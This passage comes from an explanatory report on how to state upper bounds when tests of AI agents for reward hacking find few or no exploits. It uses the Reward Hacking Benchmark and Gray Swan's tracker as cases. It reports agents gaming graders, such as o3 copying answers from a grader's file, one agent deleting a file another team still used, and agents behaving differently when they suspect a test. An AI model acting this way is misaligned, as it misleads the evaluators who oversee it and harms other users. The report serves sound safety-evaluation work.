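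A registered plan can still be wrong. Gringras planned to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, but later realised that the registered questions tested factual recall instead. Gringras added new questions in an addendum, kept the old ones as a control and disclosed the change. Preregistration should work this way, with researchers correcting mistakes where readers can see them. But preregistration doesn't make a test more sensitive, so a fully reported null result can still be uninformative.

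## How to report an upper bound on the exploit rate

"No exploits were observed" can accurately describe either 5 clean runs or 50,000. Kaur describes a laboratory that runs AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and gets no harmful answers. If the harm occurs about once in 10,000 answers, the result still supports only an upper bound of one in 174. Kaur thinks the laboratory should publish that bound, which it can calculate from the data it already has, instead of writing that it saw no harmful outputs.

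### What to put in the report

Kaur's template for a null result has 22 fields, which testers fill in once for each model and each kind of harm. The table keeps the fields that matter most in a loophole test and adds fields for the stopping rule, detection sensitivity and evaluation awareness.

| Item | Entry in the running example | How hard it is to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Runs with a completed exploit; failed attempts do not count | Easy |
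| Exploits and runs | 0 in 200 | Easy |
| Runs per environment | 20 in each of 10 | Easy |
| Upper bound, with its type and level | 1.49%, one-sided, 95% | Easy |
| Stopping rule | 200 runs, fixed beforehand | Easy if the testers had one |
| Positive control | 60 recorded exploits in 200 runs | Requires a known exploiter |
| Detection sensitivity | 30 of 45 known exploits | Requires a second detection method |
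| Rate for an acceptable agent | 2 recorded exploits in 200 runs | Hard |
| Correlation between runs | About 0.1, from the control | Hard |
| Upper bound allowing for clustering | 2.7% | Depends on the correlation |
| Evaluation awareness | Agent suspected a test in 96% of runs | Its effect on behaviour is hard to measure |
| Environments the claim covers | These ten, or others like them | Easy to state, hard to defend |

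Testers should calculate the exact bound from the 200 runs they actually did, and use a model such as the beta-binomial to give a separate bound that allows for clustering.

The exploit rate for an acceptable agent is hard to estimate because it requires a reference agent already known to be acceptable. Even if the testers trust their reference agent, 2 exploits in 200 runs are compatible with a rate of up to 3.1%. This uncertainty hardly matters if the control exploits in 30% of runs. But if the testers want to catch an agent that exploits in only 3% of runs, the two rates may be the same, and a test with no exploits would then provide no evidence about which kind of agent was tested.

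The correlation between runs is also hard to determine, because the testers have to infer it from the control. Suppose the control ran 20 times in each of the ten environments and exploited loopholes in 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12 of those runs, respectively. A standard analysis of variance gives a correlation of 0.10, but with only ten environments, a rough 95% upper limit is 0.27. The testers should therefore also publish the bound for a correlation of 0.3, which is 5.1%.

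Kaur also asks testers to state the strongest claim that their sample size supports. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, it takes 138 clean runs to halve the odds that the agent is unsafe, and 458 to cut them tenfold. The 200 runs are enough to halve the odds but not to cut them tenfold. If the unsafe rate is 0.1%, halving the odds takes 1,386 runs, so the testers can claim only the upper bound. For harms too rare for any practical test, Kaur wants testers to acknowledge in the report that a null result cannot establish whether the agent is safe, and to name the other evidence the developer relies on.

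### Extending a test after looking at the data

An upper bound also depends on how the testers decided when to stop. Suppose a developer tolerates an exploit rate of up to 1%. If 299 runs were all clean, the upper bound would be just below 1%, but the agent exploits a loophole in one of them. The developer then extends the test to 473 runs, because one exploit in 473 runs also gives a bound just below 1%. If a second exploit occurs, the developer could extend the test to 628 runs, where two exploits would again give a bound just below 1%.

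Each of these results would be sound if the developer had planned that number of runs from the start. A developer who instead extends the test twice after seeing the data gives the agent three chances to pass. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the chance of passing is 5.0% with no extension, 7.6% with one and 9.3% with two, and with no limit on extensions the agent would eventually pass.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Developers who want the option of extending a test can plan beforehand when to check the results and divide the permitted 5% error among those checks. With two checks at 2.5% each, the first requires 368 runs without an exploit instead of 299. Stopping because the money ran out does not invalidate the bound if the results did not influence the decision.

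Bayesian bounds avoid part of the problem because the posterior is the same whatever the reason for stopping, as long as the developer includes every run. But the posterior still depends on the prior, and with so few exploits the prior can matter more than the stopping rule.

### Picking out the zeros

A similar problem arises when testers run many models and highlight the clean ones. Suppose that 20 models each have a true exploit rate of 1%, and each does 200 independent runs. Each model has a 13% chance of a clean test, so two or three should be clean, and there is a 94% chance that at least one is. Someone who reads only about those models would think they were the safest of the 20, although all 20 have the same exploit rate.

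The usual correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of models. With 20 models, the upper bound for a clean model rises from 1.49% to 2.95%, and readers can then have 95% confidence in all 20 bounds at once. A company that chose one model before seeing any results can use that model's uncorrected bound of 1.49%.

Testers can also test the clean models again and calculate the bound from the new runs alone. In the example, each lucky model has only a 13% chance of a second clean test. This requires more testing than a correction but gives a tighter bound for a model that exploits loopholes very rarely.

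### Two zeros in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all now well behind the best models. The tasks come in four families: building a data pipeline, investigating a fault in service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps, which an agent can attempt singly or in chains of up to seven. Every task has an honest solution, and the instructions never mention cheating. In one run, o3 was supposed to extract a list of identifiers from a large log, but it found the list in a file that the grader used and copied it.

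Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits. The other models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 13.9%, with o3 at 11.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero the highest. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and much more common at five, after which the rate levelled off. Thaman attributes the jump to grading: agents can check their own work in the first four steps, but the fifth is the first that the grader judges on hidden data. An agent that can't tell whether its honest answer will pass has more reason to take a shortcut.

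Thaman also hardened the environments by moving the grader's files out of reach; protecting the scoring code and checking the output more strictly; verifying each step; and randomising intermediate outputs. Together, the four changes reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Each change alone left the exploit rate between 3.8% and 5.2%. Anyone reporting a null result therefore has to describe the version of the environment, because a zero exploit rate in a hardened one may mean only that the loopholes no longer worked.

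For the two Claude models, Thaman gives an upper bound of 1.3%. The results tables contain percentages rather than counts, but the description of the method suggests 240 single steps and 35 chains per model. No exploits in 275 observations would give the same two-sided limit of 1.3%. Some other figures are less consistent. DeepSeek-V3's rate on the data-pipeline tasks is 0.4%, but with about 70 observations per task family, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%. The reported average before hardening is 6.5%, but the 13 published rates average 4.6%. Exact counts would resolve these discrepancies.

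Taking the 275 as correct, the zeros support several different bounds, all one-sided at 95%.

| What the bound covers | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All 275 observations, treated as independent | 1.1% |
| The same, corrected for picking zeros out of 13 models | 2.0% |
| 240 single steps: 10 runs of each of 24 steps, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1.8% |
| The 15 chains of five to seven steps | 18% |

The last row matters most to anyone planning to give these models long jobs. Long chains produced the highest exploit rates in other models, but the two Claude models each attempted only 15, so the 1.3% is based mainly on single steps.

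The detection method also limits what we can conclude from the zeros. Thaman read 50 randomly chosen runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no missed exploits. This is also a null result, and it is consistent with exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs, several times the bound it is meant to support. Thaman therefore describes the published rates as lower bounds.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited loopholes in 1.8% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1.2% on harder versions of the tasks, which had more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. Sonnet's rate exceeds the 1.3% upper bound but doesn't contradict it, because the bound applied only to the standard tasks. Neither model's increase is statistically significant alone, but the rate rose for all 13 models.

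The two zeros are still informative because other models exploited the same loopholes and the same rules detected it, which provides a positive control. The gap between the two Claude models and o3 or R1-Zero is also far too large to be due to chance. The zeros are good evidence that these Claude models exploited loopholes less than o3 did on tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that their exploit rate is below 1.3% on longer or harder tasks.

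### Gray Swan's 0.8%

On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a reward-hacking benchmark for agents. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest of 20 scores, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a score of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

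The score is close to a null result and needs an upper bound for the same reason. Calculating the bound requires the number of runs, which neither the launch announcement by Gray Swan (2026) nor TechRadar's article gives. Faisal adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times, but doesn't give the number of variants. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs, which can't be right because no model could then score 4.1%. Five exploits would be 4.0% and six would be 4.8%.

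The table shows what 0.8% would mean for some possible totals, if all the runs were independent and every scenario had the same number.

| Hypothetical number of runs | Exploits at 0.8% | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 500 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2,500 | 20 | 1.2% |

How the exploits are distributed across scenarios may matter more than the total. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score exactly 0.8%. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample, the true share of situations in which the agent sometimes cheats could be as high as 18%. If an agent with the same score cheated occasionally in many scenarios, patching one loophole would not help much. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but it could publish the counts for each scenario without revealing the items.

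The published figures support a comparison between the extremes, because the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be chance at any plausible number of runs. The high score also shows that many of the loopholes work and that the scorer can detect their use. The exact order of the best models is less certain. The lowest of 20 scores is probably partly luck, and the announcement gives the lowest rate as 0.7%, while the press reported 0.8%. An earlier model in the same line, GPT-6 Astra, often recognised tests, so readers need to know how often GPT-6.2 Astra did.

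Gray Swan treats 0.8% as too high and says developers should aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8%, an agent that met 100 of them a day would cheat five or six times a week.

### The running example in full

The testers in the running example could write "no exploits were observed" and leave it at that. A full statement would look something like this:

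> The agent completed 20 runs in each of 10 environments, a number the testers fixed beforehand. The scorer, which does not count failed attempts, recorded no exploits in the 200 runs. For these ten environments in equal proportions, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of exploits the scorer can catch is 1.49%. For other environments of the same kind, the bound is 2.7% if runs from one environment have a correlation of 0.1, as a known exploiter's runs suggest, and 5.1% if the correlation is 0.3. The scorer caught 30 of the 45 exploits that a second method found in the known exploiter's runs. Adjusting the 1.49% bound only for missed exploits raises it to 2.2%, or to 2.8% at the lower limit of the scorer's sensitivity. In the same test, the scorer recorded exploits in 60 of the known exploiter's 200 runs, with at least one in every environment. The agent suspected it was being tested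 in 96% of its runs, and the testers did not measure how this affected its behaviour. If suspicion prevented every exploit, the rate in unsuspecting runs could be as high as 37%. These figures apply to this version of the agent, with the same tools and instructions.

Combining the adjustments into one cautious figure gives an impossible rate. If the testers divide 2.7% by the scorer's sensitivity of two thirds, and then by 4%, the share of runs in which the agent did not suspect a test, they get just over 100%.

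A product below 100% would be misleading too. It is calculated as if every unknown took an unfavourable value at once, so its confidence level is unknown. Quigley and colleagues gave a similar warning about combining several rule-of-three bounds. Some adjustments also overlap. The control's 60 recorded exploits already exclude those the scorer missed, so a likelihood ratio based on the 60 accounts for imperfect detection, and correcting it again would count the missed exploits twice.

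Separate figures are also more useful to readers. A company that will use the agent for only these ten jobs can ignore the bounds for other environments, and the testers can see where more work would help most. A perfect scorer would lower the 2.2% only to 1.49%, whereas evidence that suspicion makes no difference would remove the 37% figure. If a decision requires one number, the testers can put a probability distribution on each unknown, simulate them together, and publish that model alongside the separate bounds.

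### Using a bound to make a decision

The full statement contains six upper bounds, from 1.49% to 37%, and no recommendation, so a manager who has to approve or stop a release may find it too cautious to be useful. This objection is partly right, because someone choosing between two agents needs an estimate of each one's exploit rate, and an upper bound gives only a worst case.

A bound becomes useful for a release decision, though, once the developer has chosen what exploit rate to tolerate. The following comparisons leave aside evaluation awareness. If the developer tolerates a rate of 10%, every other bound in the statement is low enough. At 3%, the answer depends on whether the correlation is nearer 0.1 or 0.3, which the developer can find out by adding environments. At 1%, the agent could not have passed, because even 200 runs with no exploits leave a bound of 1.49%. The developer could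 have calculated this before the first run and planned a larger test.

The developer has to choose the tolerance before seeing the result. Otherwise a bound of 1.49% invites a tolerance of 1.5%.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for such decisions. Testers compare bounds with thresholds fixed in advance and never treat an unresolved question as "safe". The 3% case would therefore stay open until the developer had better evidence about the correlation, and the unmeasured effect of suspicion would stay open at any of the three tolerances. Each piece of evidence also has an expiry date and applies to an exact configuration of the system, so giving the agent a new tool would invalidate the results that depended on the old set of tools. The scheme is a sensible way to stop testers from applying old null results to an agent that has since changed, but Srivastava acknowledges that nobody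 has yet tested whether it improves decisions.

A developer who requires zero exploits may still reject an agent whose true exploit rate is acceptable. If the tolerance is 1%, an agent with a true rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 299 runs without an exploit. If the developer instead plans 473 runs and accepts up to one exploit, the upper bound with one exploit is again just below 1%, but the same agent passes 76% of the time. Developers can therefore avoid many of these rejections by planning more runs and not insisting on zero exploits.

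Official guidance gives developers little help in choosing a tolerance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and Srivastava says it sets out what organisations should achieve but not how a test result should lead to a decision. In April 2026, US agencies jointly replaced SR 11-7, their older guidance on model risk, but the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Companies' own safety frameworks could supply a tolerance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Without a threshold, a developer has nothing to compare a bound of 2.7% with and can call any clean test a pass.
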